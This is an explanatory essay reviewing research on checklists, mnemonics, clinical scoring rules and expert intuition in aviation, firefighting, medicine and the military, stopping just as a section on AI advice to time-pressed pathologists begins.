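The evidence for these large savings is weaker than it looks. Linskens and colleagues report all four differences as statistically significant, but their *p*-values match one-sided tests, which check only whether automation saves time. None of the four would be significant with the more usual two-sided tests. The pilots with the automated checklist were also younger on average (35 versus 44), which may have helped them use the touchscreen cockpit.

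The automated checklist did not significantly change how hard the pilots felt they were working. They rated their awareness of the situation lower with it in both scenarios (medians of 15 against 18.5 and 16.5 against 21), but these differences weren't significant either. Linskens and colleagues take this as support for their prediction that awareness would not change. However, with six pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. All the pilots who used the automated checklist wanted more feedback about what it had done, which suggests they had noticed the problem that worried Mosier and colleagues.

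Faster decisions were not necessarily better. After the electrical failure, the nearest airport offered only a type of approach that some airlines prohibit with that failure. No pilot in either group considered whether the approach was still allowed, not even those whose airlines prohibited it. The automated checklist had given its users more time to think about where to land, but they decided sooner instead.

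## Does it help to make experts stop and reason step by step?

Some decision aids are designed to prompt questions, such as whether an approach is still allowed after an electrical failure. They structure how a person thinks about a problem but don't list the actions for any particular emergency. Most are short enough to memorize, so an expert can use them without finding a page or looking away from the task.

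### Comparing options in the cockpit

In July 2000, a Hapag-Lloyd crew flying from Crete to Hannover could not retract the landing gear after take-off. They decided to fly to Vienna with the gear down, which greatly increased fuel consumption. The copilot then calculated that they had less fuel than they had thought, but they kept heading for Vienna instead of landing at an airport on the way. The engines stopped, and the captain glided the aircraft to a landing 600 metres short of the runway. A few people suffered minor injuries. The Austrian accident report attributed the accident partly to the crew's failure to develop alternatives.

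In *Decision-Making Tools for Aeronautical Teams*, Soll, Proske and colleagues (2016) use this accident to show why crews need a structured way of deciding. The best-known method in Germany is FOR-DEC, which Lufthansa and the German Aerospace Center developed in the 1990s. The letters stand for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The hyphen reminds the crew to stop before deciding and consider whether they have missed anything. Many European airlines use FOR-DEC, and German nuclear power plants require it in exceptional events.

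FOR-DEC requires the kind of comparison that Klein's fire commanders seldom made. Soll and colleagues asked 14 pilots about using it. All had used it successfully, mostly when the situation was complex and they had enough time. But eight found it counterproductive when time was short or there was only one obvious solution, such as landing at the nearest airport when there is a fire on board. One pilot, however, said he had more often failed to use FOR-DEC when he should have than used it when he shouldn't have.

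These are the opinions of pilots who chose to answer an emailed questionnaire. Soll and colleagues found no evaluation of FOR-DEC or any similar mnemonic in real flying. Pilots had also told them that crews sometimes use FOR-DEC to justify a decision they have already made, or because they think an examiner expects it. Using it for these reasons takes time without helping the crew decide.

A simulator study suggests that comparing options does not always hinder experts. Gontar, Porstner and colleagues (2015), in *Pilots' Decision-Making under High Workload*, gave 60 airline crews a hydraulic leak that jammed the nose gear partway and left them with about 30 minutes of fuel. The crews had to work through several procedures and choose a runway. Only 34 percent of these choices were recognition-primed, meaning that neither pilot reported comparing options. An instructor rated the crews who compared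 options significantly higher for planning and for reviewing their plans. However, comparing options gives an instructor more planning to observe, and the study did not assess whether these crews made better decisions.

### Questions about an action already in mind

Cohen-Hatton and Honey tested a less demanding prompt, which they call decision controls. Once fire commanders have an action in mind, they ask themselves three questions: Why am I doing this? What do I expect to happen? Are the benefits worth the risks? These questions fit the recognition-primed model well, because experts in that model already check an action by imagining it carried out.

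The questions should be most useful when one cue suggests an action that the wider situation makes dangerous. For example, a commander who learns that people are trapped in a building may want to send a crew in immediately. But the smoke may show that a backdraft is imminent, meaning the fire could explode when air reaches it, so the crew may have to do something else first.

In each of three experiments, half the commanders received about an hour of standard training, and the other half received training that included the three questions. Both groups practised on video of a car trapped in floodwater. They then commanded simulated incidents in virtual reality, on a training ground with real crews and equipment, or at a house the researchers had set on fire.

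Commanders with standard training tended to go straight from assessing the situation to acting, as in the earlier helmet-camera study. Those who had learned the questions were more likely to plan first in the virtual reality experiment, but showed no significant preference for planning or acting in the other two.

| Setting | Commanders | Times they anticipated developments (questions / standard training) | Average time to respond to unexpected events (questions / standard training) |
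|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual reality, three incidents | 46 | 11.8 / 5.0 | 4.5 s / 5.7 s |
| Training ground, three incidents | 10 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 1.8 s / 2.6 s |
| Burning house, one incident | 24 | 4.9 / 0.9 | 2.7 s / 1.5 s |

The increase in anticipation was significant in virtual reality and at the burning house. None of the differences in response time was significant, but the questions may still have slowed commanders down. At the burning house, the most realistic of the three settings, commanders who had learned the questions took 1.2 seconds longer on average. By a rough calculation from the reported errors, the data are compatible with anything from no delay to about 2.6 seconds. A fire commander could usually spare that time, but a pilot in a stall might not be able to.

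Some of the measured improvement in planning may also have come from commanders saying more of their plans aloud. The training had them explain their actions aloud using the three questions, and the researchers, who did the coding themselves, could mainly count plans that commanders put into words. Saying a plan aloud is useful in itself, since a crew can't follow a plan it hasn't heard. But Cohen-Hatton and Honey acknowledge that they did not measure whether communication improved or whether the decisions were any better.

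The question about risk seems the most relevant to safety, but it had the least effect. In virtual reality, commanders who had learned it mentioned benefits or risks an average of 2.4 times across three incidents, compared with 1.3 for the others. The difference was significant only at the burning house.

British fire services have adopted the idea anyway. *Decision-making*, guidance from the National Fire Chiefs Council, tells commanders to apply decision controls before acting "wherever feasible", or otherwise as soon as possible afterwards. This exception is sensible because it lets a commander pull a firefighter out of danger first, then ask the three questions about what to do next.

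### A pause for startled pilots

Fire commanders in these experiments seldom faced a threat to their own lives that they had to deal with within seconds. A startled pilot may, and a prompt to calm down could help or distract. Landman and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study with a mnemonic called COOL:

- **Calm down.** Take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
- **Observe.** Call out the basic instrument readings and what the aircraft is doing.
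- **Outline.** Work out what does and doesn't make sense, and form a diagnosis.
- **Lead.** Make a plan and carry it out.

Twelve airline pilots learned COOL and 12 others did not. Both groups heard the same briefing on startle and surprise and practised with the same kinds of failure in a simulated light aircraft. The researchers told the COOL group that controlling the aircraft always came first. Each pilot then flew four test flights in which a wing flap jammed, cargo slid towards the tail, a bird strike set off a false stall warning, or the airspeed reading gradually became wrong.

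Pilots who had learned COOL met an average of 59.6 percent of the criteria for good decisions, compared with 34.4 percent for the others. But they met only 54.6 percent of the criteria for immediate control of the aircraft, compared with 77.5 percent. Both differences were statistically significant. Some of the individual criteria show what the pilots did differently:

| What the pilot did | With COOL | Without COOL |
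|---|---|---|
| Stopped the aircraft rolling too far when the flap jammed | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Kept a safe speed after the flap jammed | 7 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Kept the nose from rising too far when the cargo moved | 2 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| Identified the flap problem | 7 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Avoided extending the flaps further | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Allowed more distance for landing with a faulty airspeed reading | 7 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

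Some pilots started the mnemonic too early. When the cargo moved, ten pilots in the COOL group let the nose rise too far. Of the eight with available recordings, five had begun calling out readings before they regained control. One took a deep breath and read out the rising pitch angle while a stall warning sounded. The pilots knew the researchers were testing COOL, so they may have been keener to use it than on a real flight.

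Starting too early doesn't explain all the poor responses. Four pilots in the COOL group let the aircraft roll too far after the flap jammed. Recordings were available for two of them, and neither had begun calling out readings before recovering. Thinking about the mnemonic may have distracted the pilots, or the difference may be partly chance.

It is also unclear why COOL improved pilots' decisions. Landman and colleagues designed it to reduce stress and help pilots reframe the situation, but pilots who used it did not report less anxiety, and both groups met exactly half the criteria for diagnosis. Nobody in either group worked out that the cargo had moved. COOL may have helped pilots notice that the aircraft was hard to control and leave themselves more margin for error. That would still be valuable, because pilots can often avoid making a problem worse even when they can't explain it.

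Some pilots found COOL too elaborate, so Piras, Landman and colleagues (2023) tried a shorter mnemonic that puts control of the aircraft first. In *Easy as ABC*, they taught 13 airline pilots to Aviate, Breathe and Check, and compared them with 12 pilots who had not learned it. Both groups faced the jammed flap and the moving cargo. The researchers looked at whether pilots avoided the full landing flap setting, which would make the aircraft much harder to control.

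The mnemonic had no significant effect. After the flap jammed, 6 of 11 pilots with the mnemonic selected full flaps, compared with 5 of 12 without it. After the cargo moved, the figures were 2 of 13 with the mnemonic and 5 of 12 without it. Stress and mental effort did not differ significantly either. The trial may have been too small to detect a worthwhile benefit, and the pilots who learned the mnemonic were more anxious by temperament than the others.

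After the cargo moved, pilots rated the new mnemonic's usefulness at 7.0, compared with the 5.2 an earlier group gave COOL. But the earlier paper describes a five-point scale, while Piras and colleagues used a ten-point one, so the comparison depends on how they converted the scores. More importantly, they did not report how quickly or how well the pilots regained control. The trial therefore can't show whether putting "Aviate" first solved the main problem with COOL.

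On real flights, pilots seem to adapt such methods to their needs. In *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues interviewed ten pilots from an airline that taught a similar "reset". All ten liked it, but they often used only some of the steps. They particularly valued checking on the other pilot and saw little use in tensing and relaxing their muscles.

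The main obstacle to starting the reset was an urge to act at once. Vlaskamp and colleagues use the term "startle paradox" for the finding that pilots need the reset more as they become more stressed, but also find it harder to start. The other pilot can help by noticing that someone is stuck and asking if they are all right, so in some emergencies a colleague is a better prompt than a memorized word, unless that colleague is equally startled.

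### Prompts for physicians

Physicians often miss a diagnosis because they settle on a wrong one early or never think of the right one, according to *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*. The paper also explains the reasoning behind checklists of possible diseases, which is that the diseases doctors consider affect what information they look for. A checklist can supply a disease the doctor hadn't thought of, but only if its designers included it. *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making* cites an experiment in which a checklist improved the diagnoses that medical residents made on a heart and lung simulator.

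Other prompts contain no medical facts and only remind doctors to question themselves. O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019) tested one called SLOW in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*. Doctors worked through ten written cases designed to mislead them, with a visible timer to add some pressure. After each case, they asked themselves whether they were sure, what was lacking or didn't link together, whether the opposite could be true, and what the worst case would be.

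Doctors who used SLOW got an average of 2.8 cases out of ten right, compared with 3.1 for those without it. About three-quarters of the 300 recruits gave up or left too few usable answers, so the researchers suggest that the trial may have been too small. But the upper end of the confidence interval is a gain of only 0.45 cases, which is below the 10 percent improvement they had hoped for. SLOW did not significantly slow doctors down, and some users may have clicked through the questions.

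In separate interviews, 20 doctors and students worked through the cases aloud, most of them using SLOW. They liked it, and O'Sullivan and Schofield thought it made their plans safer, even when the first diagnosis was wrong. That could be a benefit, since a doctor who asks about the worst case may order a test or arrange to see the patient again. But the trial scored only the answers, and the interviews had no comparison as rigorous as the trial's.

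Deliberate reflection requires more work. According to *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis*, the doctor first gives a diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that contradict it, and those that should be present but aren't. The doctor then does the same for each alternative diagnosis. Two reviews rated deliberate reflection among the most consistently successful ways to improve diagnosis. One of them, *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning* (Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly, 2016), concluded that guided reflection and cognitive forcing, in which people deliberately switch to analytical reasoning, both consistently helped.

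Cognitive forcing does not seem to help consistently. SLOW is one counterexample, and *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes mixed results, including a study by Sherbino in which training in cognitive forcing did not reduce medical students' errors. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, combined 26 studies and estimated that reasoning tools can slightly improve diagnostic accuracy.

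One reason for the mixed results may be that doctors can question a diagnosis only if they know what would count against it. In *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning*, Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) argue that training in the process of reasoning has largely failed, and they tried improving knowledge instead. They gave 91 residents in Brazil a two-hour exercise on diseases that cause either jaundice or chronic diarrhoea. For each case, the residents compared possible diagnoses, identified the findings that distinguish them, and checked their answers against experts' answers.

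A week later, the residents read about a patient with hepatitis or inflammatory bowel disease and then diagnosed new patients, some of whom had similar symptoms but different diseases. The first case was meant to bring the wrong diagnosis to mind. Residents who had studied the relevant diseases scored 0.40 out of 1 on the misleading cases, compared with 0.24 for those who had studied the other group of diseases. On cases where nothing had misled them, the exercise made no significant difference (0.36 against 0.41).

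The exercise used many of the steps of deliberate reflection, but the benefit appeared a week later, when nobody was prompting the residents to reflect, so knowledge is the more likely explanation. Comparing every finding with every plausible disease takes too long when a patient can't breathe, but the result suggests that doctors who do it in training could notice the important findings faster in an emergency.

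### Military decisions and plans

Military pilots have tried mnemonics too. In *The Evaluation of 'Product' and 'Process' of In-flight Decision-making Training*, Li, Harris and Hsieh gave 21 Taiwanese air force cadets a four-hour course on two mnemonics, SHOR and DESIDE, and compared them with 20 cadets who had no course. SHOR stands for stimuli, hypotheses, options and response. DESIDE has six steps, including setting safety objectives. Instructors had rated SHOR as best for urgent decisions and DESIDE as better when there was more time, according to *The evaluation of the decision making processes employed by cadet pilots* (2006), which reports written tests of the same cadets.

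Li and colleagues conclude that the course improved the cadets' assessment of situations and management of risk, but sometimes slowed their responses. In the most urgent simulator scenario, an engine failure around take-off, the trained cadets did not improve significantly more than the untrained ones in assessing the situation (*p* = 0.20) or managing risk (*p* = 0.14), while the difference in speed was close to significant (*p* = 0.056). In the scenario with low fuel and bad weather, which gave the cadets longer to think, the trained cadets improved significantly more on both skills (*p* = 0.046 and 0.008). The cadets had flown only about 292 hours on average, so these results are weak evidence about experts.

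Military staffs face a similar choice over hours or days. Under the US Army's formal military decision-making process, a staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action and tests each in a war game against the enemy's likely responses. The staff then compares them on agreed criteria, and the commander chooses one. In 1999 John Schmitt and Gary Klein proposed an alternative. The commander identifies one promising course of action, and the staff works out the details, tests it in a war game and fixes its flaws. The staff looks for another only if the first one fails.

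Developing only one option mainly saves time. Suppose a staff has six hours and needs 90 minutes to develop and test each option. Developing three options leaves 90 minutes for comparing them, writing orders and preparing the troops. Developing one leaves four and a half hours, which the staff can use to improve the plan or give to the units that must carry it out. But if the commander has misread the enemy, the staff may spend those hours improving the wrong plan.

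Comparing several options protects against this only if they are real alternatives. A staff that knows which plan the commander prefers can add two weak ones to fill out the comparison, much as some crews use FOR-DEC to justify what they have already decided. Developing a single option makes most sense when the mission is familiar and time is short. Against an unfamiliar enemy, a commander could still develop one option but ask one officer to argue for a different reading of the situation, which would keep much of the time saved.

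### When do prompts help?

A plausible explanation for these results is that prompts help people check a chosen action once they have dealt with the immediate danger, but hurt when they delay that action or force a needless comparison. The evidence is strongest for the harm from delay. COOL worsened flying in the first few seconds but improved later decisions, and the cadets gained least in the scenario that required the fastest response. Some airlines seem to have reached the same conclusion. Soll and colleagues list SPORDEC, a mnemonic from the airline Swiss, in which crews take preliminary action before they consider options.

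But dealing with the danger first doesn't guarantee a benefit. Aviate-Breathe-Check follows the recommended order and produced no measurable improvement. Doctors using SLOW did no better either, even though they were in no danger and had already reached an answer, which should have been ideal conditions for a check.

Surprisingly little evidence supports using prompts to check an action that someone has already chosen. COOL improved pilots' decisions, but it did so by getting them to observe before they chose an action. Decision controls do check a chosen action, but nobody has shown that they improved decisions in these experiments.

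The claim about needless comparison is the weakest, partly because "needless" is hard to define in advance. The Hapag-Lloyd crew needed to compare airports but evidently didn't think so. Crews who compared runways in Gontar and colleagues' simulator received better ratings, but a defender of the explanation could reply that this comparison was necessary. If people decide whether a comparison was needed only after seeing the outcome, the explanation can fit almost any outcome. A fairer test would have experts judge beforehand which scenarios have only one workable action.

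Knowledge seems to matter at least as much as timing. Asking "What do I expect to happen?" helps a commander who knows how fires spread to notice unexpected changes, but a beginner may have no answer. The best time for an expert to ask the question is still uncertain, because none of these trials gave the same prompt to some people before they acted and to others afterwards.

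## When does a rule or score beat an expert's judgment?

Unlike mnemonics such as SLOW, which leave doctors to weigh the evidence themselves, a rule or score weighs it for them. The doctor enters a few facts, such as the patient's age and pulse, and a fixed procedure turns them into a probability, a risk category or a recommended action. Researchers have compared such procedures with expert judgment since the 1920s. Experts have seldom outperformed the procedures across psychology and criminal justice, but in emergency medicine the procedures have seldom been better than doctors' judgment.

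### Meehl's argument

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As Recht (2025) explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Meehl asked whether an expert or a formula would be right more often if both received the same information about a person and had to predict one of a few possible outcomes, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. He concluded that the formula would do at least as well as the expert, but he thought clinicians' expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

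The earliest study he found was by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five points, 19 did. Burgess also compared the score with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists. Its predictions of success on parole were right 86 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for the psychiatrists. Its predictions of a violation were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent. The score did little or no better than the more accurate psychiatrist on each measure, but it made a prediction for every man, while the psychiatrists could call a case uncertain.

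Later reviews found a similar pattern. In 2000 Grove and colleagues combined 136 comparisons, mostly from psychology and medicine. Formulas were clearly better in 63, experts were clearly better in 8, and the other 65 were close to a tie. In 2006 Ægisdóttir and colleagues found that 52 percent of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods and 10 percent favoured clinicians. Ties were common in both reviews, but a formula that only matches an expert can still be worth using if it saves the expert's time.

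Some of this evidence is old and weak. Viljoen, Vargen and colleagues examined earlier reviews of how well experts and structured tools predict reoffending. Two-thirds of the underlying studies dated from the 1980s or earlier, and many used legal or administrative decisions in place of expert judgment. *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments* (Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues, 2025) then combined 31 studies that compared the two directly, with 45,673 judgments. The tools still predicted reoffending better, so Meehl's conclusion has held up well on the kind of question he started with.

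### Why a consistent formula wins

The usual objection is that experts notice things a formula leaves out. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will beat the formula that week. Meehl accepted this, but he wanted someone to count how often experts are right when they say a case is different. He thought that if experts do worse than the formula in those cases, people should follow the formula.

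Recht argues that once everyone agrees to judge predictions by their average accuracy, a statistical method is bound to come out best. Suppose a forecaster gives each person a probability *p*, and the outcome *y* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A common penalty for error is (*p* − *y*)², so lower scores are better. Now take everyone with identical information, and let *q* be the share of them for whom the event happens. If they all receive the same prediction, the average penalty is

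*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best prediction for each person is therefore the rate in that person's group.

But nobody knows *q* in advance. A formula estimates it from past cases, and the estimate will be poor if the cases were too few or the population has changed. Recht notes that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, although they become ineffective within years.

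The proof also doesn't explain why experts do worse, since an expert could learn the rate too. They do worse in large part because they are inconsistent. If 20 of 100 patients with identical readings have a disease, a formula that gives each patient a probability of 0.2 has an average penalty of 0.16. A doctor who says 0.1 for half of them and 0.3 for the other half, for reasons unrelated to the disease, can expect an average penalty of 0.17.

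But suppose the doctor also notices a sign that the formula leaves out, one that ten of the sick patients and none of the healthy ones have. By predicting 1 for those ten and 0.11 for everyone else, the doctor reduces the penalty to about 0.09. In this example, the extra information lowers the penalty about seven times as much as the inconsistency raises it. Real signs are seldom so reliable, but even a weaker one could lower the penalty more than perfect consistency would.

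Inconsistency can make experts less accurate than a formula. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a 1970 study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg built a formula to imitate each clinician, then tried both on new cases. The formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must have come from applying the same knowledge consistently.

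### Scores in emergency medicine

In 2017 Schriger and colleagues reviewed 171 decision aids from *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and found only 21 comparisons with doctors' judgment, according to ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018). The aid was clearly better in two and worse in six, and there was no clear winner in the other 13. One of the two successes was a neural network for patients with chest pain, which was too unwieldy for widespread use. The other was the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which helps staff decide who needs a scan or X-ray of the neck after an injury. Morgenstern (2023), in *Clinical decision rules are ruining medicine*, gives different totals for the same review, with 15 of 131 studies making the comparison. By either count, the review found no comparison with doctors' judgment for almost nine-tenths of the aids.

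*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 46 comparisons of rules with doctors' judgment across 13 conditions, including blood clots, broken ankles and appendicitis. For each, it compares how many patients the rule and the doctors classified as free of the condition, and what share of those patients actually had it.

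| Share of diagnoses the rule missed, compared with doctors | Comparisons | Comparisons in which the rule also flagged fewer patients as having the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2 | 0 |
| Similar | 36 | 9 |
| Larger | 8 | 2 |

No rule did better on both measures. In nine cases, a rule flagged fewer patients and missed a "similar" number of diagnoses, but "similar" means only that the difference was not statistically significant, and many of the studies were small. In one, 28 of 165 patients had a clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg. Doctors using their own judgment missed none of them, while junior doctors using the Wells score, which adds points for symptoms and risk factors, missed eight. In a study of sore throats, doctors would have left 7 of 15 patients with a streptococcal infection untreated, while under one of the rules all 15 would have been treated. The review counts the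 missed diagnoses as similar in both studies.

*Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, a later review of 41 studies of prognosis, found that doctors also do about as well as formulas at predicting what will happen to patients. This suggests that the contrast with Meehl's result may not arise just because his result concerns prediction, while emergency doctors mostly diagnose what is already there. However, the review rated 39 of the studies as having a high risk of bias.

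### What the expert can see

A better explanation is that an emergency doctor has useful information that the score leaves out. Meehl compared experts and formulas that had the same data, but a doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, or hear that he can't finish a sentence. Some scores include the doctor's judgment. For example, the Wells score for a clot in the lung adds points if the doctor thinks a clot is the most likely diagnosis.

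Having more information does not guarantee that an expert will beat a formula. In the studies Meehl reviewed, the clinicians often had information that the formulas left out, yet their predictions were less accurate. Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt that he understood each of them, but his assessments barely predicted how they did at the training school. A patient's colour and breathing may be more informative than an interviewer's impression of a candidate, because they are often direct effects of the illness.

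In 33 of the 46 comparisons in the emergency studies, doctors recorded their findings on a structured form, often with the same items that the rule used. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that this may have improved the doctors' accuracy. If so, part of the benefit of a score may come from making doctors look for each item, and a busy doctor could get that part from a form without adding up points.

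### Where to draw the line

A score can look better or worse than doctors depending on the cut-off. One study in the review tested the Wells score for lung clots at two cut-offs on 607 emergency patients, 61 of whom had a clot.

| Method | Patients with a clot whom it flagged | Patients without a clot whom it cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' judgment | 54% | 76% |
| Wells score, low risk if 4 or less | 59% | 78% |
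| Wells score, low risk if under 2 | 79% | 57% |

With the higher cut-off, the score performs almost exactly as the doctors do. The lower cut-off finds more clots but means testing many more healthy patients. Which cut-off is better depends on how many unnecessary tests are worth accepting to find one more clot.

A much larger study compared doctors with the PERC rule, which clears a patient only if none of its warning signs is present. Among 8,138 patients, the rule missed 4 percent of clots, compared with 29 percent for the doctors, but it flagged 76 percent of patients, compared with their 33 percent. By a rough calculation from these figures, using the rule would mean testing about 25 more patients for each extra clot found.

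Even the 29 percent partly reflects the study's design. The researchers counted a doctor as clearing a patient whenever the doctor put the chance of a clot below 15 percent. A doctor who sees a 14 percent chance of a potentially fatal clot would probably order a test, so many of these "missed" clots might have been caught in practice.

### What people say and what they do

Scores can also do worse in studies than in practice, as happened with the Ottawa ankle rules, which staff use to decide whether an injured ankle needs an X-ray. In a study of 647 patients, doctors judged that 62 percent did not need one, compared with only 24 percent under the rules. Each method caught 98 percent of the fractures, so the doctors looked far more efficient. But they probably knew that every patient would be X-rayed anyway, so a wrong guess would do no harm.

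When the decision was real, doctors were much more cautious. In a randomized trial in France, emergency doctors relying on their own judgment ordered X-rays for 99.6 percent of patients, compared with 79 percent when they applied the rules. Doctors may often know that an ankle isn't broken but order the X-ray to be safe, and a well-supported rule can give them a reason not to.

None of the 46 comparisons tested judgment combined with a score against judgment alone. A few compared the combination with the score alone. In one, 5.5 percent of patients classified as low-risk by doctors using a score turned out to have a lung clot, compared with 13.2 percent of those classified as low-risk by the score alone. That is a reason not to rely on the score alone, but it doesn't show that the doctors needed the score.

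Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues (2017), in *Systematic review of the effects of care*, found 27 randomized trials comparing care with and without diagnostic rules. In most, the main outcome was a management decision, such as whether to order a test, so those trials were not designed mainly to show whether patients ended up healthier.

### A quick look against formal triage

Triage, or sorting patients by urgency, is a good test of quick judgment because staff must do it before they know much about the patient. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* describes a study of 6,383 admissions to a Danish emergency department. A trained nurse used the hospital's standard triage tool to sort patients into four colour-coded urgency levels. A phlebotomist, who draws blood, sorted them into the same levels after only looking at the patient and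 noting the main complaint.

The formal tool and the quick look agreed barely more often than chance would predict, and the quick look was better at predicting who would die within 30 days. Its area under the curve was 0.73, compared with 0.62 for the formal tool. This measure is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as more urgent than a randomly chosen survivor, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

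Intuition does not necessarily beat formulas at triage. *Routine blood tests are associated with short term mortality*, a study from what appears to be the same hospital, fitted a formula to eight routine blood tests from 2010 and checked it on admissions from 2013. The formula scored 0.88, compared with 0.63 for formal triage. It had much better information than the triage tool, but blood tests take time, and someone has to decide who needs help before the results arrive.

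Death within 30 days is also an imperfect measure of urgency. A patient with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and will probably be alive a month later. Someone with advanced cancer may die within the month but be able to wait an hour for a bed. The phlebotomists may have been recognizing frail and seriously ill people, which is useful but not quite what the triage tool was designed to do.

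A hospital can use a score and expert judgment together. The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm, for example, combines vital signs with a nurse's basic clinical assessment. *The Copenhagen Triage Algorithm is non-inferior to a traditional triage algorithm* reports that, in a trial that randomized groups of patients, the algorithm predicted deaths better than the traditional system and short-term mortality was no worse.

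### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about intuition, because Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting its errors, but they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must have what they call high validity, meaning it is regular enough to provide reliable cues, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has this skill, because people who lack it can feel just as sure.

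An ordinary house fire meets both conditions fairly well. Heat, smoke and sound are signs of what the fire is doing, and a commander soon finds out whether the water is working. But Kahneman and Klein point out that the same commander would have had no chance to learn how a skyscraper behaves when the heat shielding on its structural supports is damaged. A formula would have trouble here too, because its designers would need measurements and outcomes from many similar fires.

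An emergency department meets the conditions for some judgments but not others. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is typical of professionals. Doctors who judge that a patient is about to collapse usually find out within hours whether they were right, but they may never hear what happened to a patient they sent home with a small clot. Their intuition should therefore be better for recognizing who is seriously ill than for deciding who can safely leave, and a score should help more with the second decision. The Danish triage study fits the first half of this prediction, but the comparisons for clots give little support to the second.

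Experts can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was good at predicting which patients on his ward would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling their tongues but didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was infecting them.

Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. When Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts over many years, the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein conclude that the task is impossible, so more experience can't help. A formula can't help either if there is no regularity for it to find.

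Formulas do best when cues are weak but still useful. Few borrowers default, for instance, and no single fact identifies those who will. A formula can use many slight clues consistently, whereas a loan officer may overlook some and weigh others differently from day to day. Kahneman and Klein add that machines outperform people in highly predictable settings, such as automatic trains at airports, where the main danger is a lapse of attention.

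These conditions are hard to use as a test. They imply that a formula should outperform experts where cues are weak, but often the only way to find out how informative the cues are is to compare experts with a formula. The conditions are more useful for ruling out intuition. If an expert has never had feedback on a particular kind of judgment, there is little reason to rely on their intuition about it, however experienced they are.

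### Fast-and-frugal trees

Most scores require several measurements and some arithmetic, which is awkward when time is short. A fast-and-frugal tree is a rule made of a few yes-or-no questions in a fixed order. At least one answer to each one leads straight to a decision, so the user can often stop after the first question. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues developed the idea as a model of how people decide well with little information.

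The best-known example comes from a Michigan hospital, where doctors were sending about 90 percent of patients with suspected heart attacks to the coronary care unit. Lee Green and David Mehr (1997) designed a tree with three questions:

1. Does the patient's electrocardiogram show a particular change, in what is called the ST segment? If yes, send the patient to coronary care. If no, go on.
2. Is chest pain the main complaint? If no, assign a regular bed. If yes, go on.
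3. Is any other warning sign on a short list present, such as an earlier heart attack? If yes, send the patient to coronary care. If no, assign a regular bed.

On the hospital's past cases, the tree assigned more of the patients who were having heart attacks to coronary care than the doctors had, and fewer of those who weren't. It also compared well with a formula that required a chart of probabilities and a pocket calculator. The result shows that a simple rule can compete with a complicated one, but it comes from a small number of patients at one hospital, so it doesn't show that other hospitals should adopt this tree.

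The order of the questions determines which mistakes the tree makes. A patient with the ST change but no chest pain goes to coronary care, but would get a regular bed if the question about chest pain came first. A doctor can see exactly which question would send a patient to the wrong place, so the tree is easy to criticize and adjust. But even strong evidence can't reverse an early exit if it comes later in the tree.

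Niklas Keller and Konstantinos Katsikopoulos (2016) developed a decision tree for military checkpoints, where soldiers have seconds to decide whether an approaching car is carrying civilians or a suicide bomber. They used records of incidents in Afghanistan. Soldiers using the tree first check whether there is more than one person in the car. If there is, they treat the occupants as civilians. If the driver is alone, they consider how the driver behaves and whether there are other signs of a threat. Keller and Katsikopoulos estimated that the tree would have reduced civilian casualties by more than half.

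That estimate comes from past incidents, very few of which were attacks, so it is much better evidence of how well the rule spares civilians than of how well it stops bombers. Soldiers would also have to see into the car, which may be impossible at night or through a dusty windscreen. And attackers, unlike heart attacks, can adapt to the rule. Once bombers learned that soldiers wave through cars with passengers, they could bring a passenger.

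## What does AI advice do to experts who are short of time?

A soldier who follows a decision tree at a checkpoint can see which question led to the answer. AI advice is usually harder to trace, so an expert who disagrees with it has to go back to the evidence, which takes time. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues had pathology experts make the same judgments with and without AI, and with and without a ten-second limit.

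### Ten seconds to judge a tissue sample

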